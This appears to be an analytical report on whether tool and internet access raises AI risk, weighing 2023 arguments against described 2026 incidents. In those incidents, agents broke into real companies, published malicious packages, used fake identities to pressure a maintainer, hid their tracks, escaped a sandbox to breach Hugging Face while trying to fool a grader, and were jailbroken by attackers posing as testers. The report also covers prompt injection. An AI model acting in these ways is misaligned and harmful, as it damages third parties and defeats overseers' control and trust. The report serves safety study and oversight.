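The measurements mostly support the reply that GPT-4 was too weak to be a good test of tool access in general. GPT-4 could not carry out a difficult plan by itself, and later models can do far longer tasks. The hacking result is a partial exception, because it concerned attacks a person had already chosen.

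Defenders of the low-added-risk view can answer that they had already tied the low risk to weak models. Nakano and colleagues made their estimate conditional on a weak model, and Hilton was also writing about weak models. If GPT-4 was too weak to do serious harm even with tools, then giving it tools added almost no risk of serious harm, so a critic who explains the quiet aftermath this way is agreeing with the low-added-risk forecast.

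For GPT-4, this answer is hard to reject. Critics such as Habryka can accept it and keep most of their position, because they were mainly worried about later models.

If the aftermath was quiet because GPT-4 was weak, it cannot also support the idea that access matters little for models in general. Christiano argued for that idea separately, on the grounds that the threshold for serious harm with web access, *a*, is close to the threshold without it, *b*. A model below *a* does no serious harm whether the gap between them is narrow or wide. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is then exactly 1, so a quiet period leaves the size of the gap as uncertain as it was in 2022.

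For some small-scale harms, GPT-4 was already capable enough for tool access to make the difference. ChatGPT could not have leaked a user's email without a connection to the user's inbox, and GPT-4 could not have exploited software flaws by itself without tools. The same may not hold for serious harm, but anyone who generalizes from GPT-4 has to include these cases.

A forecast about weak models is also useful only if people can recognize a weak model in advance. If a model counts as weak because nothing bad happened, no outcome could refute the forecast. Critics' forecasts are just as hard to refute if they always say the next model will be the dangerous one. ARC's tasks help with both problems because they measure ability before any disaster happens, and ARC had begun using them before GPT-4's release. The results gave OpenAI good reason to expect that GPT-4 would not run out of control,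 but ARC tested no fine-tuned agents and used only simple scaffolding, so the results could not show how large the safety margin was.

Testing the general claim would require a model above *a*, one that could do serious harm if it had tools. Without such a model, nobody can see how much safety comes from withholding tools. By ARC's measurements, GPT-4 was not that capable, at least when acting alone, so more uneventful years with it would not have tested the claim.

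## What happened when stronger models could reach the internet?

By 2025, the best models could do much of what GPT-4 had failed to do in ARC's tests, and many people were running them as agents. At first the harm came from people who misused them, but in 2026 it also came from agents that had not been told to attack real targets. None of the damage was large-scale, but several cases were much more serious than anything on record for GPT-4.

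### Criminals and spies with an agent

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies, and some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Claude ran commands that broke into the victims' networks, helped choose which data to take, and used stolen financial records to suggest how much to demand.

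Three months later, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. The hackers got around Claude's refusals by pretending to be a security firm doing defensive tests. Claude's mistakes slowed them down, because it sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as secret.

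The government-linked hackers of early 2024 had used OpenAI's models mostly for translation, research and debugging, which a model can do without tools. Tools mattered in the 2025 cases because, although a chatbot could have written the same code, someone would have had to run every command and paste the results back. An agent mainly let a state-backed group with skilled staff attack more targets at once, while a lone criminal might not have been able to attack 17 organizations without one.

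These attacks hit real organizations, so they are stronger evidence than a researcher's demonstration. But nearly all the details, including the 80–90% estimate, come from Anthropic, which published little technical evidence that outsiders could check.

### A test with the internet switched on

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a test that turned out to be the closest thing to a direct trial of internet access. The test compared two "cyber ranges", simulated networks that an agent must break into to find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), seven models made a total of 122 attempts. AISI let them use the live internet, as a human attacker could, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking.

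On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They stopped the tests within about an hour. They then found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in the records, across 10 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
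| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions were part of a single Mythos 5 agent's sustained attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. One agent left public notes offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts.

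The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI did not find the lack of harm very reassuring. It wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Christiano described the agent as having broken into a maintainer's email, but AISI's list of the most significant behaviors includes no such break-in.

GPT-5.6 Sol did less. OpenAI (2026) reported that the model reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public, registered accounts with outside services, and exposed a server containing attack code to the internet. The setup did not work, and there is no sign that it affected anyone.

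AISI had made this behavior more likely in several ways. It had removed the filters and had not told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet, although OpenAI notes that the instructions did list which networks were in scope and named several systems that were not. In some runs, a setup mistake led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed. But some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so the mistake cannot fully explain the behavior. AISI does not know when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or whether they thought it was all part of the exercise.

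AISI had opened the internet connection itself, so no agent had to escape. It had considered the risk acceptable with earlier models, and admitted that it had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

### An internet connection left open by mistake

That same month, Anthropic went through 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found. An outside company, Irregular, had built some of the tests. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. In six of the runs, Claude models got into the real systems of three organizations:

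- **Opus 4.7** attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target. It extracted passwords and other credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it recognized that the system was real, and it carried on.
- **Mythos 5** published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python programmers install software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.
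- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

A later search turned up a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

Anthropic reached two of the first three organizations before publishing, and neither had noticed the intrusion. This shows that a model can break into a real company without the victim or the model's developer knowing for months. GPT-4 was much less able to do so, but the lack of public reports in 2023 and 2024 is still weaker evidence of low added risk than it might seem.

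Anthropic first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models, because the models had been told that nothing was real. It changed its mind after a longer investigation and reported that Mythos 5 had explained away considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the setting was real, the model still went ahead, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

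### Ability and inclination

Access alone does not explain why these models caused trouble and GPT-4 did not. ARC had also let GPT-4 agents use the web and had overridden their refusals, and one agent got stuck trying to open a web-hosting account. Mythos 5 faced a similar obstacle when it needed a phone number to register an email address. It tried and failed to find money to buy a number, then found an email provider it could use.

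Ability explains the difference between 2023 and 2026 quite well, but it explains the differences among the 2026 models poorly. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%, though both were among the strongest models available. The runs also influenced one another, since some agents used what others had left behind. The five remaining models had about nine runs each, too few to show that they were safe. A model that took unsanctioned actions as often as Mythos 5 would still have about a 12% chance of taking none in nine independent runs.

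Anthropic's follow-up experiments suggest that models differ in how inclined they are to take harmful actions. Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. If only ability mattered, the newer models would not be expected to take such actions less often. Anthropic thinks changes in training may be responsible but did not find a definite cause. It is also cautious about the result because the models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated.

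The internal research model, which was about as capable as Mythos 5, stopped its attack by itself. But when Anthropic reran the episode from various points, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped only by luck.

The thresholds *a* and *b* are the levels of ability at which a model could do serious harm with and without web access, respectively. They don't account for whether the model is inclined to do harm. A model above *a* with an internet connection still has to take the harmful action, either on its own or because someone tells it to. Better training could therefore lower the added risk of access even as models become more capable, and careless training could raise it without any gain in ability.

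### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company tried to keep its models off the internet by running many training and testing tasks in sandboxes without a direct connection. Agents could install software through Artifactory, an internal package server that did have a connection. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the server, used them to reach the internet, and eventually broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

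| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server, and around this time an OpenAI team notices some of the activity |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the agents, but they advise that stopping the test is not required |
| 4 July | The agents' activity causes the server to fail |
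| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests after closing the flaws it has found |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board on the server and get back onto the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who is responsible |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to the agents and then to the connection with Hugging Face |
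| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), written while the attacker was still unknown, reported no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

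The agents did all this to pass ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into software through a particular weakness. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198, some of which may be impossible, made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. When agents could not solve their task honestly, they kept looking for other ways to pass.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behavior. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers to their tasks. But they believed the automatic grader would also check how they had got the answers,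 so they looked for ways to fool it, and many attacked Hugging Face for clues about how the grader worked. OpenAI's grader did not make that check, so the agents could have handed in their answers without attacking anyone.

Several agents recognized that the attack was wrong. Some refused to take part, and one asked the others for consent before emailing a stranger, which they firmly refused. Another hesitated over an unauthorized attack but went ahead after a fellow agent posted the word "GO". A Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026) said the agent there "wasn't trying to break things".

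For the outside review, Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI and read mostly material from 7 to 13 July. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the reviewers did not think it had removed anything important without saying so.

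The damage to Hugging Face was limited, but the incident comes closer to loss of control than anything else in this record. From 8 to 19 July, agents acted outside their permitted environment without OpenAI stopping them. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* relays the writer Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves and a truly rogue one, which has escaped its servers and acts to evade human control. These agents had not copied themselves anywhere. Some did try to tamper with records of their work, but Greenblatt (2026) wrote that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. OpenAI shut them down once it understood what they were doing.

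### More cases from OpenAI

Hugging Face was one of many sites the agents had been on. On 4 September 2026, researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that the wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years, and that the researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by agents. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had used the wiki to trade tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode.

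The wiki was a stranger version of the WebGPT team's worry that a model might edit Wikipedia and then cite its own edit. Training had rewarded some of the bad behavior behind the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI found that one agent had received a high score for copying a program it was supposed to recreate, and that attempts to probe the testing environment became more common as training went on. Habryka's fear of "reinforcement learning on the internet" fits these agents much better than it fitted WebGPT.

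On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more cases, summarized in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). One model searched public code for other people's access keys and made up earnings data when it could not get the real figures. Others put files on public websites without asking, in one case despite instructions to use only local files.

Ten days later, Huamani and Burke (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that OpenAI's agents had also used two Securities and Exchange Commission websites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways. OpenAI found that the agents had obtained only public information and changed nothing. Transluce, a lab that evaluates AI systems, added that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried a rudimentary hack on a Department of Education website. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect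 on its systems.

By mid-October, OpenAI's public list contained 19 incidents. In one of the latest, an agent got around a block on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it and spent money from it. Forlini (*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026) noted that most of the 19 had happened in May or June and that OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them only months later.

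Most of these cases are minor. Reading a public census table in an unexpected way is hardly harmful, and a human researcher might have done the same. OpenAI also found more cases partly because it looked harder after July. Still, these cases make it difficult to treat Hugging Face as a freak accident, and they show that agents can overstep their limits even during routine work such as collecting statistics.

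### Did access make the difference?

The AISI and Anthropic cases support the view that access matters. In both, an open connection let models reach real people and companies. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended, and it found no deliberate attempt to escape in the three it first disclosed. These models seem to have been at a stage where an internet connection determined whether they could cause harm, at least of a limited kind.

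The Hugging Face intrusion is better evidence for the other side. Hilton had argued that the more capable a model is, the less access it needs to do damage, and these agents needed only a package server. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that withholding direct internet access "proved insufficient". Christiano's view, that a model that is dangerous with internet access would probably be dangerous without it, also looks stronger than it did in 2022.

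However, OpenAI had given many agents shared access to a complicated piece of outside software with its own internet connection. The incident therefore does not show that the much heavier restrictions Habryka wanted would have failed.

The barrier was useful even though the agents got past it, because doing so required actions that set off alarms. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July came 14 and 6 days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If OpenAI had given them internet access, there would have been no break-in at its own server to notice. People misjudged the warnings, so the warnings did not prevent the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) came to much the same conclusion from OpenAI's report.

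Hilton's other argument was that heavy restrictions would hinder research too much to be worthwhile. The organizations involved have since accepted more of that hindrance. Forlini reports that OpenAI has blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation. AISI now requires a positive reason for opening a connection. In August, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and it described the delays to its research as significant. These decisions suggest that the people who run the tests now consider network restrictions valuable, even though they have seen one fail.

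None of the incidents was a controlled experiment. The three organizations used different models and tests, and none set out to measure the effect of internet access. A proper comparison would give the same model the same tasks, instructions and filters under three conditions: full internet access, a leaky restriction like OpenAI's, and strict isolation.

### Ordinary use and production safeguards

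People use agents widely for ordinary work, and AISI knows of no clear sign of similar behavior outside testing. AINews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reported that OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents covered tens of millions of interactions. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged for signs of internet access. It found no other cases as serious as the four it already knew about.

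How rare the behavior seems depends very much on which runs one counts:

| Runs counted | Runs with serious or unsanctioned actions | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AISI's hacking tests with open internet | 10 of 122 | 1 in 12 |
| Anthropic's first review of cybersecurity tests | 6 of 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic's transcripts with signs of internet access | 7 of 9.2 million | 1 in 1.3 million |

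The rates are not strictly comparable, because AISI counted some actions milder than the intrusions Anthropic counted. The lowest rate is probably closer to the truth for someone who has an agent tidy a spreadsheet, but it is irrelevant to a criminal who deliberately gives an agent a hacking task and an open connection.

Ordinary use has also had some problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before the company disclosed its role at Hugging Face, describes how a long-running model being tried out internally failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring based on what it had learned, and then restored limited access. This is close to the process Hilton had hoped for, in which limited use reveals problems before they do much damage. The same process went wrong in the Hugging Face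 case, where OpenAI had warnings from late May and did not act on them in time.

OpenAI also argues that its customers' agents have protections that the test agents lacked. It repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ordinary products, and found that these could reduce the models' tendency to attack outside systems more than 100-fold. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

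A 100-fold reduction is large, but the remaining risk depends on the starting rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unprotected agent attacks an outside system in 1 of every 50 very hard hacking tasks. With the protections, it would do so in 1 of every 5,000, so a million such tasks would still produce 200 attacks. Monitoring could catch many of those if somebody acted on the alerts.

There are other reasons to be careful with OpenAI's claim. The company called some of these experiments preliminary, and it had improved the monitoring using lessons from the incident before applying it to the old records. The outside researchers did not examine the safeguards. Anthropic's similar check of its own protections had mixed results. The filters on one of its public models would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, but a monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed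 the Mythos 5 case because it too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

The hackers of 2025 had already shown that people can get past production safeguards, using prompts that got Claude to help them through Anthropic's commercial product. Such safeguards also work only while the developer controls how the model runs. OpenAI expects open-source models to reach comparable abilities soon, and anyone who runs such a model on their own computers can leave the filters out. Filters can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, the safety filters blocked them, and they had to use an open model instead.

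## Did the 2023 launches make it normal to give models more access?

By 2026, companies were giving AI agents far more access than ChatGPT had in 2023. The precedent reply is that the 2023 launches are partly to blame. This means that if OpenAI had not connected ChatGPT to the web and to outside services that year, stronger models would have received less access, later access, or access with better safeguards.

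The 2023 launches made it normal to give models more access only if they changed what companies did next. The disappearance of the 2023 restrictions doesn't show this by itself, because there could have been another reason for it, such as customers wanting agents that could do more. The launches may have put pressure on competitors, as the Center for AI Safety suggested at the time and as Habryka had feared would happen with WebGPT. Or the quiet aftermath may have made people feel safe enough to take the next step, the sort of bad habit Zvi Mowshowitz included in his list of ways plugins might add risk.

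### What became of the restrictions

OpenAI never presented its restrictions as permanent. In the launch announcement, it wrote that cutting the code interpreter off from the internet limited what the tool could do but was "the right initial tradeoff".

OpenAI loosened the rules within three months. Function calling, released in June 2023, let API developers skip the confirmation step that plugins required. In the announcement, OpenAI acknowledged an exploit in which text returned by a tool contained instructions for the model, and said it was working on this and other risks. Custom GPTs, released in November 2023, kept the plugin mechanism under a new name.

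Anthropic took a bigger step in October 2024 with "computer use". Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* explains that Claude looks at screenshots, counts how many pixels to move the cursor, and clicks or types. Claude doesn't need a service built for AI and can submit almost any form that a person can. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, an agent that worked in a browser on OpenAI's servers. Willison called the demonstration version "understandably cautious" because it often stopped to ask for confirmation. OpenAI's staff took over to enter credit card details.

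ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, combined Operator with a research tool and a terminal where the model could run commands. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) calls this the first time users could ask ChatGPT to take actions on the web, but the 2023 announcement had already mentioned booking flights and ordering food through plugins. OpenAI presumably meant actions on ordinary websites, rather than through the purpose-built services it preferred then.

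OpenAI kept the limit to GET requests, which fetch data without submitting any, only in the ChatGPT agent's terminal. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the terminal could use these requests to download images and certain datasets, while the agent's visual browser could fill in forms. OpenAI also switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent so that a malicious web page could not extract private details from it. A "Watch Mode" paused the agent on sensitive sites, such as a bank's, when the user stopped watching. OpenAI wrote that it might revisit each of these precautions.

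By early 2026, agents were also working on people's own computers. In March, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Claude could operate a user's Mac, asking for permission before using each new application. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had already gone viral. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Codex app to bring its coding models* that OpenAI's coding models helped build it. Whoever runs an open-source agent decides which restrictions apply, so OpenAI's 2023 rules could not restrict OpenClaw.

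| Restriction in March 2023 | What a company later allowed | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The browser cannot submit forms | Agents click and type on ordinary websites | October 2024 (Anthropic), January 2025 (OpenAI) |
| The code interpreter has no internet access | The agent's terminal can download some files | July 2025 |
| Browsing happens on an isolated OpenAI service | Codex and Claude can work on the user's own computer | By early 2026 |
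| Plugin developers must build a confirmation step | API developers may leave it out | June 2023 |
| Most users wait about eight weeks for plugins | Plus subscribers get the new agent within days | July 2025 |

OpenAI's 2025 launch announcement did not mention the rules that had protected publishers from the 2023 browser.

Companies said they were giving models more access to make them more useful. OpenAI admitted that the new agent's "overall risk profile is higher" even with its safeguards. It expected to keep adjusting how much oversight users had to provide, so that the agent would become more useful while staying safe. It did not argue that the quiet record of 2023 had shown the old limits to be unnecessary.

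OpenAI may once have intended to be stricter, according to one report. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter in 2023 that an OpenAI cofounder had once said the company would treat POST requests, which submit data, with much more caution. The newsletter does not name the cofounder or quote the remark, so it is hard to tell whether this was a plan or a passing comment. OpenAI still blocked POST requests in its own browser in 2023 and in the agent's terminal in 2025, but it let third-party plugins use them from the start.

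New safeguards also appeared as old ones disappeared. ChatGPT agent had automated filters for prompt injection and a list of blocked websites. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse bank transfers and to ask for confirmation before actions such as buying something or sending an email. In tests, the model asked in 91% of the cases where it should have, a figure OpenAI considered an underestimate. In critical cases such as payments, it asked at least 99.9% of the time.

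A trained behavior is still less dependable than a rule in the software. If the 91% figure were accurate and each action were independent, a task with ten ordinary actions that needed confirmation would have about a 61% chance of including at least one the user never approved.

### How NASA got used to a known fault

In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* was destroyed shortly after launch because an O-ring, a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets, failed. Engineers had seen O-ring damage on earlier flights, and Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how they tried repeated fixes, including heat-resistant putty. The shuttle kept returning, and NASA came to view the problem as an acceptable risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied how an organization can come to accept a danger it knows about, called this process the "normalization of deviance".

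The same thing happened with *Columbia*, which was lost in 2003 after a piece of foam struck it. Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that the warning signs were not clear to the engineers. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage might be followed by one with little or none, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Others were weak, because they came from circumstances so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. Damage that occurred often enough became routine, and engineers took the repetition as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted.

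NASA stopped flights for faults it recognized as a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct. But with schedules to keep and funding to secure, it would not stop for a full study of a problem the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Senior officials also depended on the project engineers for their information. Each review that approved a flight became part of the basis for approving the next.

The space shuttle flew 24 times without a disaster before *Challenger*, but a run that long is still compatible with a failure rate of almost 12% per flight, by the exact version of the rule of three.

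In 2025 Johann Rehberger, who had shown how a web page could steal an email through ChatGPT's plugins, applied Vaughan's idea to AI. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes his main argument, which is that companies let language models take consequential actions although the models do not reliably follow instructions, particularly when an attacker has planted text for them to read. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so companies relax or stop having people check. Rehberger wrote that these companies "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

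Willison had also worried about this, wondering whether anyone would care about prompt injection without a headline-grabbing case of real economic harm.

Prompt injection fits Vaughan's account well. OpenAI knew about the weakness before it launched plugins, and its agent still had it in 2025. In one set of difficult tests, a malicious page was designed to make the agent find private data and send it out, and the model resisted only 67% of the time. These tests left out OpenAI's other defenses, so the finished product may have done much better. OpenAI published the figure and warned users about the risk, but it was selling a product with a known fault in its main component and relying on other layers to contain it.

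The idea fits tool access as a whole less well, because deviance requires a norm. NASA's O-rings were not supposed to erode, but AI companies had no settled rule that language models should stay off the web. OpenAI had given WebGPT web access in 2021. The reported remark about POST requests is the closest thing to evidence of a broken rule, and it is thirdhand.

The comparison also makes AI companies look better than they should in one respect. NASA was judging the shuttle by earlier flights of much the same machine, while a company that becomes less cautious because GPT-4 did no harm is judging a more capable model by a weaker one's record.

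### How near misses change people's choices

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested part of this process in experiments. They define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to prevent a failure. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) reports an experiment in which students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager's decisions. The mission succeeded in one version, narrowly escaped failure in another, and failed in a third. Participants rated the manager significantly differently after a failure, but about as highly after a near miss as after a success, apparently giving the manager credit for luck.

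Dillon and Tinsley then found that participants who knew about an earlier near miss chose a riskier option than those who did not. The results suggested that these participants felt safer without necessarily concluding from the near miss that failure was less likely.

Under Bayes' rule, the quiet aftermath of GPT-4 may justify only a tiny increase in confidence, but people can feel much safer than that and act on the feeling. An engineer might agree that a harmless year is weak evidence about the next model and still be more willing to connect that model to a company's email.

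Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) later found, in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, that the effect depends on how people interpret the near miss. Their scenarios involved evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water. People took more risks when they saw the earlier event as a disaster that did not occur, but seeing it as one that almost happened counteracted this effect and encouraged them to take precautions.

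These experiments tested how people judge set situations, so they can't show how a company will behave over several years. GPT-4's first year also may not have been a near miss, because if the model was too weak to do serious harm, luck had little to do with the outcome. Rehberger's email attack is a better example of one, since a criminal could have found the same weakness first.

The 2026 incidents are even better examples. AISI restricted internet access after recognizing how narrowly its tests had avoided doing harm, as one would expect from the 2012 experiments.

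### Altman's two hours

In January 2026, Sam Altman told developers that he had resolved not to give Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, full access to his computer, but changed his mind after two hours. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman admits he broke his own AI security rule*, he gave in because "the agent seems to really do reasonable things". He expected that other users were doing the same.

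Altman worried that failures might be catastrophic but so rare that people would gradually come to think "YOLO and hopefully it'll be okay". He also thought a model's flaws could go unnoticed for weeks or months, and that the security systems needed to deal with this did not exist.

Two hours of good behavior provide very little evidence about rare failures. An agent that did something disastrous once every thousand hours, on average, would still have a 99.8% chance of getting through two hours without doing so.

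Altman gave a slightly different explanation in an interview transcribed in Sozai's *Frontier Models & AI*, saying that his rule had lasted about two hours "because it was so useful". Both explanations may be true, but they support different accounts of why access grows. Relaxing the rule because Codex behaved well would be normalization. But if he relaxed it because checking every step was a nuisance, the cause was demand, and he might have done the same after a year full of accidents.

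Neither explanation mentions GPT-4 or plugins. His experience is good evidence that even someone who knows the risks can quickly become less cautious. But the agent he was using persuaded him, so this is weak evidence that the 2023 launches had that effect.

### Would it have happened anyway?

The March 2023 plugin launch hardly set a precedent for letting language models read the web, because earlier models already did. OpenAI listed several of them as inspiration for its browser plugin, including its own WebGPT, Facebook's BlenderBot 2 and a version of Google's LaMDA. Microsoft had also given the public access to GPT-4 with a search engine in February.

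The launch of ChatGPT plugins was more of a precedent for letting models take actions. Most earlier systems looked things up, while plugins could also send a message or place an order. Programmers could build agents that did this without plugins, as LangChain and Auto-GPT showed, but plugins were new in offering it to ordinary subscribers with OpenAI's approval.

Users had also been asking for plugins since ChatGPT came out, according to OpenAI. According to the Center for AI Safety's summary of a working paper on the labor market, tools such as plugins would raise the share of jobs potentially exposed to chatbots from 14% to 46%. A company that withheld tools from its models would therefore have given up much of their expected economic value.

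The best evidence that the launches made wider access normal is that Anthropic followed with its own Zapier connection a week later. Pressure from OpenAI is a plausible explanation, but a week is little time to plan, build and test such a connection. Zapier was already offering one to developers, so Anthropic may have started before it knew OpenAI's plans.

The effect of restraint by OpenAI would have depended on whether other companies needed a leader to follow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five other companies could have launched something similar, and each had a 30% chance of doing so in any year regardless of what OpenAI did. The chance that none of them would launch within two years is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so OpenAI could have delayed such launches but done little more. If each company had only a 5% chance per year without a leader, that figure would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and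 OpenAI's decision would have mattered a great deal.

Internal records could help distinguish these possibilities. If Anthropic and Google had already scheduled similar products before 23 March 2023, pressure from OpenAI could at most have changed the timing. Records of later safety reviews would show whether staff cited the uneventful history of earlier products as a reason to give a new model more access. Companies have published little of this material, and their public announcements are a poor substitute, since companies are unlikely to say publicly that they judged a product safe because the previous one was.

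The history of third-party plugins also suggests that demand did more than precedent to expand models' access. Plugins had every advantage that precedent could give them, but few people used them, and OpenAI closed them after a year. Its models kept gaining access in forms that people wanted more.

The access AISI gave models in its tests favors precedent as the explanation, because a government body has no customers asking for convenience. But the precedent was AISI's own experience with earlier models, and AISI does not trace the decision back to ChatGPT in its account. AISI also wanted the access to make its tests realistic.

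The reaction to the 2026 incidents supports the same conclusion. OpenAI blocked access to the live internet during training and testing, which shows that a company can reverse a habit of giving access. But by September it was rolling out always-on agents to customers, so access kept growing where people would pay for it, even though it had shrunk where it was mainly a convenience for researchers.

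Demand therefore seems to explain most of the growth in access, while habit better explains why the checks on access did not keep up. The 2023 launches probably contributed to both by showing customers what was possible and making it seem ordinary, but there is little evidence that they were necessary for either.

### The case that early access set good precedents

A precedent can also be useful. In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, Hilton had expected early work with models on the web to "set good precedents" as well as reveal problems.

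Some evidence supports this. Researchers demonstrated prompt injection against ChatGPT when the likely loss was someone's email. OpenAI gave no success rates for attacks on plugins in 2023. By 2025, tool use had become a regular subject of safety testing, and that year OpenAI published separate scores for several kinds of injection, for confirmations and for risky financial requests.

Anthropic made the most explicit case for early access when it released computer use in October 2024. It argued that the feature mainly made a model's existing skills easier to apply and added little to them, so the harms to worry about were present-day ones such as spam and fraud. To check this, Anthropic assessed whether computer use raised the risk of the catastrophic threats covered by its safety policy. It found that the model still belonged at AI Safety Level 2, which required no stronger measures than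 those already in place.

Anthropic concluded that it was probably better to introduce computer use early and "begin grappling with any safety issues before the stakes are too high" than to add it for the first time to a much more dangerous model. Later models would need Level 3 or 4 protections because they presented catastrophic risks, and computer use might make those risks worse.

The model was weak. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, it scored 14.9%, compared with 7.7% for the next best system. People usually score 70–75%. It once stopped a long screen recording by accident and lost all the footage. Anthropic had trained it on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access. Anthropic steered the model away from posting on social media, registering web domains and using government websites, and developed classifiers that check whether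 someone is using the feature and whether harm is occurring.

This is a good argument if the problems that appear in the weak model are the ones that matter in a strong model, and if the developer solves them before the strong model arrives. Prompt injection meets the first condition but not yet the second. Willison wrote in January 2025 that Claude's computer use had fallen to a prompt injection attack "at the first hurdle", and OpenAI's agent was still vulnerable that July.

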